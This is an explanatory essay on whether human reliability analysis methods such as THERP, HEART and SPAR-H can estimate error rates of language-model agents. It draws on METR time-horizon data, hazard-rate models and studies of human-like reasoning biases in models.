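# Language-model agents and human operators as sources of error: where the comparison holds and where it fails

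## What is human reliability analysis, and why apply it to language-model agents?

Human reliability analysis (HRA) is a family of methods for identifying the errors people may make in a task and estimating how often they will make them. Engineers developed it mainly for nuclear power plants and later applied it to other industries where a mistake can cause a major accident. Language-model agents now do some of the work people used to do, and their errors, like people's, seem to vary with the task and the circumstances. Some safety researchers have therefore asked whether HRA, or parts of it, could be applied to these agents.

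A language model is a program that takes in text, computes a probability for each possible next fragment, picks one, and repeats. Training sets the numbers inside it, called weights, in advance. A language-model agent (from here on, an agent) is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so that it takes actions as well as writing text. Suppose an engineer wants an agent to compare last night's pump readings with their limits and open a repair ticket for any pump outside them. The prompt contains the agent's standing instructions and this request. The model writes a command to fetch the readings, an ordinary program runs it and adds the result below the prompt, and the model uses all of this text to write its next command. Everything the model can read at a given moment is its context, and one attempt at the job, from request to final answer, is a run. Two runs of the same job can differ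 because the model usually picks its words partly at random. *Safe Systems with Unsafe Agents* (Bellay, Balint and colleagues, 2025) points out that an agent's output also becomes part of its input, so what the model wrote three steps ago can affect what it writes now.

A human operator is a person who runs or supervises a technical system, such as a reactor control room. Operators watch displays, respond to alarms, follow written procedures and step in when automatic controls are not enough. In *AI and Operational Boundaries*, Bye (2026) divides this work into detection, diagnosis, action planning and action, and sees possible uses for AI in every phase.

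### Why a risk analyst needs a number

Nuclear risk analysis starts from three questions, which Bye takes from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC): what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences? In training slides, the NRC asks the same questions about human actions and warns that people may be a bigger source of risk than hardware in some safety-critical applications. A qualitative analysis can stop at judging how serious the danger is, but a quantitative one must produce a failure probability, as Paté-Cornell explains in *Quantitative Risk Analysis* (2025).

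An invented example shows how an operator's failure probability enters a risk calculation. A plant loses its main cooling pump once in ten years, and the backup pump fails to start once in every 100 demands. When the backup fails, the operator has to open a bypass valve by hand and fails to do so once in 50 attempts. The accident then happens 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.00002 times a year, or once in 50,000 years. This rate can't be calculated without a figure for the operator, and if the true figure is one in five, the accident is ten times as frequent. If an agent controlled the valve instead, the calculation would need the agent's failure probability.

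In *A Comprehensive Review of Human Error in Risk-Informed Decision Making* (2025), Xiao, Zhu and colleagues cite estimates that human failure causes between 50 and 90 percent of accidents, depending on the industry. They also caution that the label "human error" tends to hide how a system fails, which is a reason to treat those percentages with some suspicion.

Agents and people will often work side by side, so the analyst needs error rates for both. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) gives an illustrative example in which a person spots 80 percent of hazards and an AI system spots 60 percent. A hazard gets past the pair only if both miss it. If their misses are independent, that happens 0.2 × 0.4 = 8 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for the person alone. In this example, a rather weak assistant more than halves the failures, and the pair's failure rate can't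 be calculated from the assistant's accuracy alone.

The acceptable failure rate depends on the application. Bye remarks that 94 percent correct answers might be good enough for some applications, whereas nuclear process control requires failure rates of around one in a million. A 6 percent failure rate is about 60,000 times higher than that.

### Pumps, programs and people

Engineers can measure the rate at which hardware fails. In a batch of new pumps, a few fail early because of manufacturing defects. The failure rate then stays roughly constant for a long period before rising as parts age. During the constant period, the chance that a pump fails within a time *t* is 1 − e^(−λt), where λ is the failure rate. For a pump that fails on average once in 100,000 hours, the chance of a breakdown in a given day is about 0.00024. Engineers estimate λ by running many pumps of the same type, which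 they can treat as interchangeable, and counting the failures.

Software does not wear out. Its faults are present from the time they are written, and the program fails every time an input triggers one, and only then. For example, a program that averages sensor readings by dividing their sum by the number of sensors reporting can run correctly for years, but it will crash whenever no sensor reports. The program's probability of failure is therefore the probability that such an input occurs in use. The natural remedy is to find the fault by checking the program against its specification, then remove it.

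Human error can't be traced to a faulty line of code, and no single failure rate describes it, because its probability depends on the task and the conditions. An operator who has closed the correct valve on a thousand quiet days may close the wrong one on a night with three alarms sounding and a badly labelled panel. At its simplest, human error probability is the number of errors divided by the number of opportunities. In *Neural Network Based Human Reliability Analysis Method in Production Systems*, Jamshidi and Sadeghi (2021) give the example of ten errors in twenty opportunities, a probability of 50 percent. In a lathe workshop with three workers, they also had each job done at least 100 times under various combinations of time pressure, stress, poor procedures and other conditions. Failure probabilities ranged from about 3 percent to about 20 percent. Three workers are far too few to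 generalise from, but the spread suggests why an average over all conditions would be of little use to an analyst.

### From THERP to IDHEAS

The first HRA methods grew out of hardware reliability. According to Simon French, early analysts treated the human as another component that could fail, and traced the consequences through a fault tree, the diagram engineers use to show how component failures combine into an accident. The best-known of these methods is THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction. Alan Swain and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States worked on it from the 1960s, at first for the assembly of nuclear weapons, and it reached its settled form in Sandia's 1983 *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications*. The analyst breaks a task into small steps, such as reading a meter or turning a switch,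 looks up an error probability for each step, adjusts it for conditions such as stress, and combines the results. The analyst can then include human errors in the same calculation as equipment failures. The handbook was also meant to help users recognise equipment, procedures and working practices that make errors more likely, so that the plant could improve them.

Breaking a task into steps is slow, so HEART (the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique), which Jeremy Williams introduced in the mid-1980s, treats the task as a whole. The analyst matches it to one of a few generic types, each with its own starting error probability, and then picks from a list of "error-producing conditions", each with a multiplier. Unfamiliarity with a rare but important situation, for instance, can multiply the error probability by up to 17. The analyst can also apply part of a multiplier, so if the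 unfamiliarity is about half as bad as it could be, the factor becomes (17 − 1) × 0.5 + 1 = 9.

By the 1990s some researchers thought these methods focused on the wrong thing. According to a paper John Wreathall co-wrote, reviews of real incidents were pushing the field towards the circumstances that lead people into unsafe actions. Erik Hollnagel's CREAM (Cognitive Reliability and Error Analysis Method, 1998) uses nine common performance conditions to judge how much control a person has over the situation, on a scale of four modes from "scrambled" to "strategic". The error probability follows from the mode. ATHEANA (A Technique for Human Event Analysis), which the NRC sponsored in the same period, goes further in this direction. Its analysts look for ways an accident could depart from its expected course and make a wrong action look right to a well-trained crew. Experts then judge how likely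 the error is in each scenario, without starting from a table of standard values.

SPAR-H (Standardized Plant Analysis Risk-Human Reliability Analysis), whose 2005 manual is NUREG/CR-6883, reduces the analysis to a short worksheet, which takes less work than more thorough methods. The newest family, IDHEAS (the Integrated Human Event Analysis System), added an account of which part of the thinking goes wrong. Xing, Parry and colleagues (2017) described its first version, and *The General Methodology of An Integrated Human Event Analysis System (IDHEAS-G)* (Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra, 2021) describes the general framework. The NRC's IDHEAS-ECA variant breaks a human action down into five mental functions (detection, understanding, decision-making, action execution and coordination between teams) and calculates the error probability from the ways each can fail and the factors that influence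 it.

Despite their differences, most of the methods take a standard value and modify it by a set of context factors, as Skogstad, Boring and Hayes (2024) summarise in *Challenges in Applying Human Reliability Analysis in Systems Containing Artificial Intelligence*. SPAR-H uses the simplest form of this procedure.

### SPAR-H worked through

The analyst first decides whether the task consists of diagnosis, action or both. *SPAR-H Step-by-Step Guidance* (Whaley, Kelly and colleagues, 2011), written for NRC analysts, defines diagnosis as all cognitive processing, from working out what is happening in the plant to simply deciding to act. Action covers only execution, such as pressing a button or turning a dial. Diagnosis has a nominal error probability of 0.01, and action has one of 0.001. Because almost every real task involves some thinking, the analyst normally includes both and adds the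 two probabilities, which gives 0.011 under ordinary conditions.

Next come the performance shaping factors, the conditions that raise or lower the error probability. SPAR-H has eight. Most of their levels stand for normal, degraded and severely degraded performance, as Boring and Blackman explain, and some factors have a level for better-than-normal performance as well. For diagnosis the levels and multipliers are these:

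| Factor | Adverse levels | Favourable levels |
|---|---|---|
| Available time | inadequate: failure certain; barely adequate: 10 | extra: 0.1; expansive: 0.01 |
| Stress | extreme: 5; high: 2 | none |
| Complexity | high: 5; moderate: 2 | obvious diagnosis: 0.1 |
| Experience and training | low: 10 | high: 0.5 |
| Procedures | missing: 50; incomplete: 20; poor: 5 | symptom-based: 0.5 |
| Ergonomics (displays and controls) | missing or misleading: 50; poor: 10 | good: 0.5 |
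| Fitness for duty | unfit: failure certain; degraded: 5 | none |
| Work processes | poor: 2 | good: 0.8 |

A factor has a multiplier of 1 if it is at its ordinary level or if the analyst has too little information about it. Some multipliers are different for action. For example, low experience multiplies the probability of a wrong action by only 3.

Say a crew has to find the cause of a falling water level. Unexpected alarms are sounding (high stress, 2), several systems have failed at once (high complexity, 5), and the relevant displays are badly laid out (poor ergonomics, 10). The multipliers combine to 100, and 0.01 × 100 = 1.0. Taken literally, the crew is certain to fail. With worse conditions the product climbs past 1 and stops being a probability at all. When three or more factors are adverse, SPAR-H therefore requires a correction:

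$$\text{HEP} = \frac{N \times P}{N \times (P - 1) + 1}$$

HEP is the human error probability, *N* the nominal value and *P* the product of the multipliers. Here HEP is 1.0 / (0.01 × 99 + 1) = 1.0 / 1.99, or about 0.50. The correction multiplies the odds of failure by *P*, whereas the simple version multiplies the probability. Odds can grow without limit while the probability stays below 1. In this example, a probability of 0.01 is odds of 1 to 99, and multiplying those odds by 100 gives 100 to 99, slightly above even.

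Because the correction applies only when at least three factors are adverse, adding stress can make a crew appear more reliable. Two adverse factors with multipliers of 10 each bring the diagnosis probability to 1.0 with no correction. Adding high stress triggers the correction, which lowers the result to about 0.67. An analyst who knows the method will not take that drop at face value, but it shows that these calculations are rules of thumb.

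Judging the factors is the harder part, because one circumstance can fit under several headings. Whaley and colleagues warn against counting it twice. If a crew has only five minutes to act, the analyst should count the shortage of time, but should not also rate the task as complex merely because it feels that way in five minutes. They add that stress often results from the other factors. If the stress in the water-level case came entirely from the complexity, the analyst would leave stress at its ordinary level. Two adverse factors would remain, so no correction would apply, and the estimate would be 0.01 × 5 × 10 = 0.50. Whether stress is counted separately barely changes the estimate in this case, but under milder conditions it could double it.

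In two smaller final steps, the analyst adjusts the estimate for dependence, the degree to which one failure makes another more likely, and sets a minimum for the final figure.

### The case for borrowing, and the first objection

Language-model agents are software, but they are difficult to analyse as software. Bye thinks software analysis is adequate for some machine learning. For example, engineers can confine a trained controller that regulates the level of a tank to a few inputs and outputs, test it, and check that the same input always yields the same output. Bye does not extend this view to large language models, because they sometimes make things up. Bellay and colleagues reach a similar conclusion. An engineer can vouch for a deterministic agent by examining every pairing of a state with an action, but a language-model agent has no such list to examine and no specification to read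 instead. Its behaviour comes from billions of learned numbers, and Skogstad and colleagues doubt that anyone can reliably predict what such a system will do by studying them.

Hardware methods do no better, because a model's weights do not wear out and a single failure rate for an agent would average over easy and hard jobs, as it would for an operator. That leaves the third pattern, in which errors depend on conditions. Bellay and colleagues describe language models as so sensitive to context that a small change in the input can produce a surprisingly large change in the response. If an agent's errors do depend on conditions, a method that starts from conditions at least addresses the right cause.

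The other reason to apply HRA to agents is that they do similar work. An agent that reads a procedure, interprets a set of readings and chooses a next step is doing what an HRA worksheet describes, often using documents written for people. Safety engineers also have long practice in building dependable systems around people whose inner workings they cannot inspect. They assume errors will happen and design the system to catch them. Bellay and colleagues want to apply this approach to agents, and some of the parallels they draw are easy to accept. A worker without the right resources corresponds to an agent without access to the right software interface, and a worker who lacks knowledge corresponds to an agent whose reference material is missing or out of date.

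The weakness in this argument is that a method like SPAR-H can work only if a short list of conditions accounts for most of the variation in the error rate and the rest roughly averages out. The instability that Bellay and colleagues describe is a reason to give up on checking an agent state by state, but it could equally be a reason to doubt that eight factors, or even eighty, would capture what makes an agent fail. Finding out which it is requires measuring how agents behave.

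The first objection to applying human reliability analysis to language-model agents is that its numbers come from people. Whaley and colleagues base the 0.001 error probability for action on error rates for simple physical acts and on psychologists' catalogues of human slips and lapses. An agent issues commands and cannot make a physical error such as turning a dial too far. The multipliers also come from people. Extreme stress, which multiplies the error probability by 5, is associated with a feeling of threat to one's physical well-being, self-esteem or professional status, and the guidance lists heat, noise and radiation among its causes. Fitness for duty concerns a person's physical and mental state. Nobody has shown that a factor of 5 means anything for a system without a body or professional status, and it would be a coincidence if it were correct.

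HRA specialists have been cautious about applying their methods to AI. Bye expects existing methods to keep working for the human role in a plant that uses AI, because they are built around the human, but does not say the same of the AI. Skogstad and colleagues consider entering the AI system on the worksheet as part of the operator's surroundings, under ergonomics, complexity or training. They note that the existing values "would not have been set with this system in mind", and they would prefer new task types and new factors. In 2024, the idea of treating an AI system more like a person than like software seemed to them like science fiction.

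The objection has less force against the parts of HRA that don't use human error rates. For example, the consultancy Human Reliability proposes extending hierarchical task analysis, a standard way of breaking a job into steps, to show which steps belong to the human, which belong to the AI agent, and what information passes between them. The objection applies partly to the multiplication, which assumes that each condition scales the error probability by its own factor whatever the other conditions are. If vague instructions triple an agent's failures and a confusing tool doubles them, the two together should produce about six times as many, as long as failures remain rare. Engineers could test this directly on agents, without using human error data.

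## Do an agent's errors depend on task and context as an operator's do?

HEART's generic task types show how strongly an operator's errors depend on the work. Williams's original table gives each of the nine types a nominal error probability and a range around it, and eight of them run from work that is entirely new to the person to work with almost no room for error:

| Type of task (shortened) | Nominal error probability | Range |
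|---|---|---|
| Totally unfamiliar, done at speed with no real idea of the consequences | 0.55 | 0.35–0.97 |
| Changing or restoring a system's state in one attempt, without supervision or procedures | 0.26 | 0.14–0.42 |
| Complex, needing much understanding and skill | 0.16 | 0.12–0.28 |
| Fairly simple, done quickly or with little attention | 0.09 | 0.06–0.13 |
| Routine, highly practised and quick, needing little skill | 0.02 | 0.007–0.045 |
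| Changing or restoring a system's state by following procedures, with some checking | 0.003 | 0.0008–0.007 |
| Completely familiar, done several times an hour by a trained and motivated person with time to correct errors | 0.0004 | 0.00008–0.009 |
| Responding to a command while an automatic system correctly interprets the plant's state | 0.00002 | 0.000006–0.0009 |

The ninth type, with a value of 0.03, is for tasks that fit none of the descriptions.

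The top value is 27,500 times the bottom one, whereas HEART's largest multiplier for a single condition is 17, so the choice of row matters more than almost anything the analyst does afterwards. Suppose a crew follows a procedure to restore a cooling system, under about half of the worst possible time pressure. The maximum multiplier for time pressure is 11, so the factor here is (11 − 1) × 0.5 + 1 = 6. The row for restoring a system by procedure has a value of 0.003, which gives an estimated error probability of 0.003 × 6 = 0.018. If the analyst classes the same job as "complex", the estimate is 0.16 × 6 = 0.96.

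Bell and Williams (2016) checked HEART's numbers in *Consolidation of the HEART Human Reliability Assessment Principles*. They went through some 25,000 papers and found 180 with usable error data on HEART's conditions. In light of thirty years of new research, they kept 32 of the 38 original conditions and their multipliers unchanged. They also thought the task types looked well supported, but wanted more work on how widely error rates vary within a type.

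### Measuring difficulty in human time

The closest counterpart for agents comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and ranks tasks by how long they take a skilled person. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the tasks are mostly self-contained jobs in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a program can mark automatically. METR hires professionals with about five years' experience on average, gives them the same instructions as the agents, and asks them to work as fast as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, it counts as a two-hour task. For some tasks, METR has no reliable times and uses an expert's estimate. The professionals start with no background knowledge of the job, so their times are closer to a new hire's than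 to those of someone who knows the project.

METR then runs an agent on each task, normally six times, and fits a curve to the results:

$$S(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here *S* is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The value *h* is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the chance of success is one half. It measures only difficulty. When agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than a person would.

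In March 2025 the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. By May 2026 METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Using new, harder tasks, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, horizons of up to 27 hours for public models and a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

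METR measures *t* on people, yet *t* also predicts when an agent will fail. This is the strongest evidence that an agent's errors depend on the task as a person's do. Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais (2026) note in *Beyond the Leaderboard* that in the first data, models succeeded almost every time on tasks that took people under about four minutes, and less than 10 percent of the time on tasks that took more than about four hours.

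The horizon estimates are rough. When METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake in March, the horizons of some recent models fell by up to 20 percent. ErnestScribbler (2026) found in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that a systematic error in the human times as large as the spread between individual people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation of the analysis. A factor of 2.3 is not alarming in HRA, where HEART's range for a complex task runs from 0.12 to 0.28.

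People fail METR's tasks too, so a 50 percent success rate may be better or worse than a person's. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* therefore measures the length of the longest tasks on which a model is at least as reliable as METR's human testers. This horizon doubled every 1.9 months, while the 50 percent horizon doubled every 6.8 months over the same period. An analyst deciding whether to replace an operator with an agent would want the same comparison made with operators instead of programmers.

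### A constant chance of failure per minute

A 50% horizon says little about the reliability that a plant needs. To get from one to the other, an analyst has to know the shape of the curve at high success rates, where METR has few data. The philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested a very simple shape. Suppose an agent that has made no fatal error so far has the same chance of making one in each further minute of human-equivalent work. This chance is the hazard rate, and a constant hazard rate is also what engineers assume for a pump in mid-life. Success on a task of length *t* is then

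$$S(t) = 2^{-t/T}$$

where *T* is the 50% horizon, which now works like the half-life of a radioactive element. Doubling the length of the task squares the chance of success. An agent that has a 50 percent chance of completing Monday's work has a 25 percent chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

Ord explains this by treating a long task as many subtasks, where the agent fails the whole task if it fails any one of them. THERP uses the same arithmetic for a chain of steps with no chance of recovery. Ord's formula fitted METR's 2025 data about as well as METR's own curve did, though it has one adjustable number and METR's has two.

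Rearranged, it gives the longest task on which an agent reaches a required success rate *p*, which is *T* × log₂(1/*p*). For a horizon of 27 hours:

| Required success rate | Longest task, in human time |
|---|---|
| 50% | 27 hours |
| 80% | 8.7 hours |
| 90% | 4.1 hours |
| 99% | 23 minutes |
| 99.9% | 2.3 minutes |

Each additional nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, divides the length of the longest permissible task by ten. At the failure rate of one in a million that Bye wants for nuclear process control, that task would take a person about a seventh of a second.

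METR sorts tasks by length, while HEART sorts them by familiarity, procedures, care and checking. The formula gives an agent with a 27-hour horizon a 5 percent chance of failing a two-hour task. In HEART, an operator who restores a system by following a checked procedure has a nominal error probability of 0.3 percent, whether the job takes two hours or twenty minutes. METR's results therefore support the general idea that error rates depend on the task, but not HEART's way of grouping tasks.

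### Evidence against a constant rate

Ord noticed that METR's human testers did not fit a constant hazard rate. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, and still more than 20 percent of the time on tasks of twelve hours. At a constant hazard rate, they would have succeeded on only 0.4 percent of the twelve-hour tasks (Ord's essay gives 6.25 percent, but twelve hours is eight half-lives). People may be better than agents at catching and repairing their earlier mistakes. The human data may also mix strong and weak workers, with the strong ones accounting for most of the successes on long tasks.

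Later analyses found that agents also depart from a constant hazard rate, though less than people do. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) describes a 2026 study by Hamilton that replaced the exponent *t*/*T* with (*t*/*T*)^κ. If κ is 1, the hazard rate is constant, and if κ is below 1, failure becomes less likely per minute as the task goes on. Hamilton estimated κ at about 0.37 for people and between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models. Ord then accepted that agents' hazard rates probably fall during a task.

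For a safety analyst, a falling hazard rate is bad news. If two agents have the same 50% horizon and one fails less towards the end of long tasks, that agent must fail more at the beginning, which makes it less reliable on short tasks. With a 27-hour 50% horizon, the 99% horizon is about 15 minutes if κ is 0.9 and less than a minute and a half if κ is 0.6. METR does not publish 99% horizons. Measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

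Zhao argues that curves like these cannot show what happens during a task, because they mix tasks of different difficulty. Suppose that at every length half of the tasks are hard, with a half-life of one hour, and half are easy, with a half-life of ten hours. Average success falls from 100 percent to 25 percent over the first ten hours of task length, but only to 12.5 percent over the next ten. The curve flattens even though no task's hazard rate changes. Ord had raised the same possibility in a 2025 footnote.

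Repeated runs suggest that a 50 percent success rate largely reflects a mix of tasks an agent reliably completes and tasks it reliably fails. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR's GPT-5 agent succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had had a 50 percent chance of success on each task, all six runs of a task would have had the same result only about 3 percent of the time. Most of the uncertainty therefore came from which task the agent got, and much less from variation between runs.

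When Zhao used the agreement between runs to separate these effects in METR's data, the evidence for a falling hazard rate disappeared, and for some leading models the data suggested a rising one. That conclusion holds only if the first steps of a long task are as easy as the same steps in a short one, so Zhao tested this on two small open models. In one experiment, Qwen3-8B worked through a chain of simple sums in which each answer fed into the next. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, and in 573 of 800 when it continued to step 48. In a repeat with new problems and the model's recommended settings, the failure rate on steps 19 to 24 was 1.8 percent when the task ended at step 24 and 13.4 percent when it continued to step 48. The other model, gpt-oss-20b, showed a larger drop on longer chains. Much of the effect came from the longer lists of numbers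 in the prompt, a mild form of the decline that long contexts can cause.

These results count against giving each step its own fixed error probability, as THERP does, but they support adjusting that probability for conditions. Task length behaved much like an error-producing condition, multiplying failures on the first 24 steps by about 2.2 in the first experiment. In the repeat, it multiplied failures by about 7 on the last six of those steps but hardly increased them on the earliest ones. A single multiplier for "long task" would not capture this variation. The test involved arithmetic without tools, so the figures themselves do not apply to agents at work.

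### The same model under different working conditions

Other conditions can also change an agent's error rate, sometimes by much more than HEART's multipliers allow. Models normally write out their reasoning before they answer, and preventing this puts them in a similar position to an operator who has to diagnose a fault without pausing to think. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* tested an OpenAI model under this restriction and put its 50% horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes. Public models that can reason and use tools reach as much as 27 hours. The two figures come from different sets of tasks, so the ratio between them is only suggestive.

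Real workplaces are also messier than METR's tests. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and worse still when people judged the whole result instead of using automated scoring. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the commentator Ramez Naam (2026) compares METR-style projections with figures that OpenAI and Google have released on their own work. Naam calculates that at 80 percent success the projected horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. The projections start from other benchmark scores, which may explain part of the gap. Even so, an analyst who applied a nominal error probability from METR's tasks to an office or a control room could be wrong by a factor larger than HEART's largest multiplier.

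### Errors that resemble human reasoning errors

Psychologists know a good deal about which situations lead people to which mistakes, and methods such as ATHEANA rely on this knowledge. If the same situations led language models to the same mistakes, an analyst could apply it to them even without using human error rates.

Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion sounds true. The argument "All pumps are machines; some machines are noisy; so some pumps are noisy" has a true conclusion that doesn't follow from the premises, since the noisy machines might all be fans. In experiments that Jonathan Evans and colleagues published in 1983, people accepted 71 percent of invalid arguments when the conclusion was believable and 10 percent when it was not. They accepted 89 percent of valid arguments when the conclusion was believable and 56 percent when it was not.

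In *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* (2024), Andrew Lampinen, Ishita Dasgupta and colleagues gave several language models arguments that varied separately in logic and believability, to separate their effects on the models' answers. Like people, the models reasoned more accurately when the content supported the logic. The models' confidence was also related to how long people took to answer the same questions, which suggests that some of the difficulty is shared.

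The same study found a counterexample in the Wason selection task, where people see four cards and a rule such as "if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other", and choose which cards to turn over to check it. Most people get this wrong. The larger models did much better, and their mistakes followed a different pattern. Tiwalayo Eisape and colleagues similarly found that the larger versions of Google's PaLM 2 were more logical than the smaller ones and than people, but still made some characteristically human errors. In 2025, Marco Valentino and colleagues reported that open models still showed belief bias, confusing plausible arguments with valid ones. They raised accuracy by up to 15 percentage points by adjusting the models' internal activity.

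Anchoring is the tendency of an estimate to shift towards an irrelevant number. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a rigged wheel in front of people and asked what share of United Nations members were African countries. The median guess was 25 percent after the wheel stopped at 10, and 45 percent after it stopped at 65. Jiaxu Lou and Yifan Sun, in *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), gave models such as GPT-4 misleading hints and found that the answers shifted with the hints. Telling the model to ignore the hint or to reason step by step did not remove the effect. In an earlier test that is closer to an agent's work, Erik Jones and Jacob Steinhardt placed related but wrong code before a programming problem, and OpenAI's Codex model adjusted its solution towards that code.

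An agent or an operator who finds a colleague's mistaken diagnosis in a maintenance log could go wrong in the same way, so human biases are worth testing for in agents. They are a much weaker guide to agents' error rates, because these experiments mostly used single questions and models older than the agents of late 2026. The results for PaLM 2 also suggest that some of the biases shrink as models improve. The causes may differ too. A person may accept a believable conclusion to save effort, while a model may accept it because such sentences are common in its training text, so a remedy that works for people may not work for models.

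### When easy and hard change places

Some tasks that people find easy are hard for models, and vice versa. Ord gives the examples of simple spatial reasoning and intuitive physics, which people do quickly and AI systems get wrong, and rote mathematics, which takes people a very long time and AI systems very little. In September 2025, the ClockBench test asked models to read pictures of analogue clocks. People got 89 percent right and the best model 13 percent. Two months earlier, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind had solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. THERP treats reading a dial as a basic step with an error probability of a few in a thousand, and no analyst who judged difficulty by human performance would have predicted the models' clock-reading score. Models have improved greatly since that test, and clocks may no longer be much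 of an obstacle.

Models' abilities are still uneven across tasks. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that in METR's November 2026 tests, models that could complete day-long programming tasks fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments, and METR's staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful. One likely reason is that developers train models heavily on problems whose answers a program can check, and answers to questions of judgment are harder to check this way. METR expects models' time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

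Even within software, the time a task takes a person is an uneven guide to how hard it is for a model. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) estimated the difficulty of 228 tasks for 26 AI models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time, then rose steeply for longer tasks. A table that gave separate error probabilities to three-minute and thirty-minute tasks would therefore use a distinction that matters for people to separate tasks that are almost equally hard for the models.

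Suppose an analyst nevertheless uses HEART's types for an agent, and a plant has ten procedures that count as complex. The agent always completes eight of them and always fails the other two. Its average error probability of 0.2 is well within HEART's range for complex tasks but wrong for all ten procedures. If the plant mostly uses one of the two that the agent fails, the agent will fail most of the time. Trying again won't help, although an analyst who treated the attempts as independent would expect two failures in a row only 4 percent of the time. Operators' error rates also differ from task to task, but HEART assumes that tasks of one type are similar enough for a single range to cover them. GPT-5's results on two-hour tasks are far from meeting that assumption, since it either always succeeded or always failed on two thirds of them.

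Task types for agents would therefore have to group jobs by how often agents fail at them, rather than how often people do. Input length and whether a program can check the answer are plausible criteria to try first. Familiarity may still belong on the list, but it would have to mean familiarity to the model, whose training data may not include a procedure that every operator in the plant knows by heart.

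## Can an agent's errors be classified with taxonomies of human error?

Agents and human operators may make the same kinds of error even if they find different tasks hard. For example, a technician who replaces the wrong filter and an agent that edits the wrong file may both have carried out a sound plan badly. If the kinds of error match, safety engineers could reuse much of what they know about preventing each kind, even though human error rates don't apply to agents.

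### How psychologists sort human errors

In 1983 the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen distinguished three levels at which people control their actions. At the skill-based level, a person carries out a well-practised action with little conscious attention, as when an operator silences a familiar alarm. At the rule-based level, the person recognises a type of situation and applies a rule for it, such as "if the tank drains while the inlet is open, look for a leak". At the knowledge-based level, no known rule fits, and the person has to work out what to do from an understanding of how the plant works.

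The psychologist James Reason built on these levels in his 1990 book *Human Error*. In a slip, the plan is right but the action is wrong, as when an operator means to close one valve and closes the one next to it. In a lapse, the person forgets a step, often after an interruption. In a mistake, the action goes as planned but the plan is wrong, because the person applied an unsuitable rule or misunderstood the situation. Slips and lapses occur mainly at the skill-based level, and mistakes at the rule-based and knowledge-based levels. Reason put deliberate breaches of a rule, which he called violations, in a separate category.

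These distinctions matter because the remedies differ. More training does little to stop a skilled operator from closing the neighbouring valve by mistake, since slips are most common in work that people know well. A differently shaped handle might prevent that slip, but it won't help an operator who has misdiagnosed the problem and closes the valve they meant to close.

Accident investigators also want to know what made the error likely. The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS), which Scott Shappell and Douglas Wiegmann published for aviation in 2000, has four levels, and investigators can look for a separate remedy at each. Suppose a pilot misreads the altimeter in bad visibility and descends too far. The pilot's error is an unsafe act, and the bad visibility is a precondition for it. If a supervisor had paired two inexperienced pilots, that is unsafe supervision, and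 if the airline had cut its training budget, that is an organisational influence.

Rasmussen's levels are hard to find in a language model, which computes each fragment of text in the same way whether the task is routine or new. The closest parallel is between answering at once and writing out reasoning first, but practice on the job doesn't move an agent from one to the other. Even so, models make at least one kind of error that looks like a classic slip, in which a strong habit displaces an intended action and someone who sets out for the shops on a Saturday drives to work instead. R. Thomas McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-4 to decode a simple cipher that shifts every letter by a fixed number of places. It was right 51 percent of the time when the answer was a probable sentence and 13 percent of the time when the answer was improbable, though the steps are identical. GPT-4 dates from 2023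 and the figures are surely out of date, but one would expect this pattern if common wording displaces the correct answer much as a habit displaces an intention.

### The dirty dozen, applied to agents

Bellay and colleagues began with the causes of error. Aircraft maintenance has a well-known list of twelve, the "dirty dozen", which Gordon Dupont compiled at Transport Canada in 1993. Bellay and colleagues propose an agent counterpart for every one. Lack of resources and lack of knowledge have the plain counterparts described earlier, a missing software interface and missing reference material. Six of the other rows vary more in quality:

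| Human cause | Proposed counterpart in an agent | What they share |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of communication | The agent receives too little information about the system, or its own output is incomplete or unclear | A mechanism |
| Norms | Norms implicit in the model conflict with required policies | Part of a mechanism |
| Distraction | Other text in the context draws attention away from the agent's policies | Part of a mechanism |
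| Complacency | The agent relies too much on its training when new information calls for a change | Mostly a name |
| Lack of awareness | The agent's training data ends before the latest developments | Mostly a name |
| Lack of assertiveness | The agent's output is not relevant enough to whoever uses it next | A name |

A night shift that is not told an alarm is disabled can make the same error as an agent whose prompt omits that fact. The cause is the same, and the same handover note prevents both errors. Bellay and colleagues give another example, a software tool labelled "deliver pizza" that fires a cannon, which presents an agent with the same problem as a mislabelled switch presents to a person.

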